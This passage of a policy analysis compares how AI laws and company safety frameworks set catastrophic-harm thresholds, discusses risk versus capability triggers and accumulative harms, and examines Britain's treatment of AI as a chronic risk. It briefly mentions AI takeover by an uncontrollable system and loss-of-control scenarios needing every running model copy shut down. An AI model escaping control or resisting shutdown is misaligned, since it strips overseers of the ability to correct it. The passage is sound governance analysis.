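Company policies work in a similar way. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its threshold for victims is at least 40 times the one in the state laws. Matching 2,000 people with $200 billion implies $100 million per person, five times the state laws' figure. But OpenAI requires safeguards once a model reaches a "High" capability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, even if it doesn't expect thousands of deaths.

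Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards.

| Text | People harmed | Type of harm | Role of likelihood | Main duty |
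|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No minimum | Harm to health, safety, rights or society | Part of the definition of risk, without a figure | Assess and reduce systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50, or $1 billion, in one incident | Death, serious injury or property damage, in three kinds of incident | "Foreseeable and material" | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same | Same | Same | Same, with faster incident reports |
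| Illinois' SB 315 | Same | Same | Same | Same as New York's, with yearly audits |
| OpenAI, April 2025 version | Thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Death, grave injury or economic damage | Harm must be plausible, and capability is the trigger | Add safeguards before release, and during development at the top level |
| Anthropic, 2023 version | Thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars, as examples | Large-scale devastation | Capability is the trigger | Strengthen security and safeguards |
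| Google DeepMind, 2025 version | No number | Severe harm from misuse or loss of control | Capability is the trigger | Match safeguards to the capability level |

Companies prefer capability triggers because they can test a capability before anyone is hurt. The risk depends on much more. For a biological attack, a simple estimate is

extra deaths a year = attempts a year × increase in the chance of success × deaths per successful attack.

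Laboratory tests provide evidence mainly about the middle factor. They can't measure how many people would try, or how well hospitals and vaccines would limit deaths. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore create very different risks if one sold its model only to screened laboratories and the other let anyone download it.

Setting a capability trigger also requires a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. Somebody has to decide, for example, that helping a novice make a weapon is dangerous enough to require safeguards but helping a trained chemist work slightly faster is not. That decision depends on a rough idea of how many people might die and how likely that is, even if nobody writes it down.

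### Setting a limit on the risk itself

The researchers Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that companies should make that judgment explicit. They recommend risk thresholds, which state how much risk is too much. For example, a company could set a limit, in percentage points, on how much its model may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. The company would then use this risk threshold to choose its capability thresholds.

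Suppose a company will accept at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that its model leads to an attack killing more than 1,000 people (the figures in this example are invented). If 20 groups a year seriously attempt such an attack, the model may raise each group's chance of success by no more than 1 in 200,000. If 200 groups try, the limit falls to 1 in 2 million. The company can then ask which capabilities would raise a group's chance by more than that.

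A single threshold for all large disasters would be too crude. If a company accepted a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a disaster that killed more than 50 people, expected deaths would be about 0.05 a year if the disaster killed 51 people and 1,000 a year if it killed a million. Separate limits for different sizes of harm solve this problem. To keep expected deaths at 0.05 a year, the company could allow a yearly chance of about 1 in 20,000 for a disaster that killed 1,000 people and 1 in 20 million for one that killed a million. Regulators apply the same idea when they draw sloping lines for chemical plants.

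Limits for individual models don't control the total risk either. If 30 models each had an independent 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 1 in 330. No company can settle how large the total risk should be or how to divide it, which is a good reason for governments to set the limits. Koessler and her colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to do so.

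The main difficulty is estimating whether a model meets the limit. If testers ran 1,000 realistic trials of an attack and none succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. That is 600 times the increase the company could allow if 20 groups tried the attack. Nobody can run enough trials to show that the rate is within the limit, so the company would have to rely on experts, whose estimates of AI risks vary enormously. A company that wants to release a model also has a motive to choose low estimates.

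For these reasons, Koessler and her colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk thresholds to justify them. This seems right, because outsiders can see and challenge the assumptions behind even a poor estimate of the number of attackers, but they can't check a capability threshold given without any reasoning.

### Harm that builds up over many incidents

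The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A "decisive" catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a takeover by an AI system nobody can control. In an "accumulative" one, smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken society, until a shock it could once have survived makes it collapse.

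The state laws cover single, decisive events. If AI agents killed 40 people in each of 1,000 separate incidents, 40,000 people would die without any one incident passing the threshold. If agents stole $1,000 from each of 2 million people, the loss would be twice the $1 billion threshold but might count as 2 million incidents. The laws don't define a "single incident", so a court might treat thefts by one faulty model over one weekend as a single event. It is much less likely to do so for thefts by many models over three years. New York's original text counted victims without requiring a single incident, but it covered only weapons and crimes by unsupervised models.

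Adding up victims over a year would solve only part of the problem. In Kasirzadeh's account, the small harms also make later shocks more dangerous. Suppose a country has a 0.1% chance of collapsing after a major attack on its power grid, and years of fraud, disinformation and lost trust raise that chance to 5%. An attack is then 50 times as likely to cause a collapse, even though attacks are no more likely and the earlier harms may have killed nobody. An expected-loss calculation can include this effect, but only if analysts look for it.

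OpenAI's framework makes such harms easy to leave out. It prioritizes risks whose harm would be instantaneous or irremediable, and most of the harms on Kasirzadeh's list are gradual and, at first, reversible. This choice makes some sense because a slow harm gives people time to respond. Responsibility for such harms is also harder to assign. If 50 companies each cause a fiftieth of the damage, it may be hard to show that any of them "materially" contributed.

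The accumulative account has its own weakness, because almost any social problem could be described as a step towards collapse. To rank such a problem against a pandemic, analysts would need evidence of how much it reduces a society's ability to recover, and there is little so far. Regulators could start by tracking totals across companies. Starting in 2028, New York will publish combined figures on critical safety incidents, but thousands of small frauds that injure nobody would normally not qualify.

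### Britain's separate lists for AI

The British government treats AI as a chronic risk, so the National Risk Register doesn't score it. AI is instead one of 26 risks in the government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025).

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* gives none of its 26 risks a likelihood or impact score. It explains that assessments based on probability work less well for systemic, long-lasting problems. Officials instead reviewed the evidence, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another. The entry on AI covers biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, lost jobs and an arms race between countries. It also describes how AI could make acute risks worse, for example by helping people design biological weapons or carry out more sophisticated cyberattacks.

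This method suits harm that accumulates. In one of its exercises, organisations combine several chronic risks. The example is a firm that faces more AI-designed ransomware during a skills shortage, when it can't hire people to defend its systems. But the entry on AI doesn't cover a sudden loss of control.

In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that loss-of-control scenarios were in a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. He didn't directly say yes or no. The UK Government still classed AI as a chronic risk in the guide to the July 2026 edition, which has 95 entries. But officials who update the register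 must show how AI and other chronic risks affect the acute ones.

There are good reasons for this arrangement. AI can do harm through cyberattacks, weapons and infrastructure failures that are already in the register, so a separate AI entry might count the same deaths twice. Existing emergency plans would also help, since a hospital needs the same generator whether an AI agent or a storm cuts off its power. Specialists in a technology department may understand loss of control over AI better than general emergency planners. A score from 1 to 5 could also make a very uncertain probability look settled.

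The last reason is weaker than it seems, because the register could show a range. The expert forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2030, 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress, would span likelihood scores from 1 to about 3. A disaster that killed a tenth of Britain's population would kill nearly 7 million people, so at those probabilities the expected toll would be about 5,000 to 67,000 deaths. The pandemic's range, over a slightly longer period, was 42,000 to 210,000. The ranges overlap, but officials can't see this when the two risks are in different documents and only one has a score.

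A sudden loss of control would also meet the government's definition of an acute risk, a discrete event that requires an emergency response. It might need preparations that a general plan doesn't include, such as a way to find and shut down every running copy of a model, or a developer's engineers on call. In 2020, Britain didn't have enough contact tracing, partly because planners had put coronaviruses in the wrong category. The government could reduce the chance of a similar mistake by adding a loss-of-control scenario to the register and leaving AI's gradual harms in the chronic analysis. The new entry could give a range for the scenario's likelihood and note which deaths are already counted in other entries.
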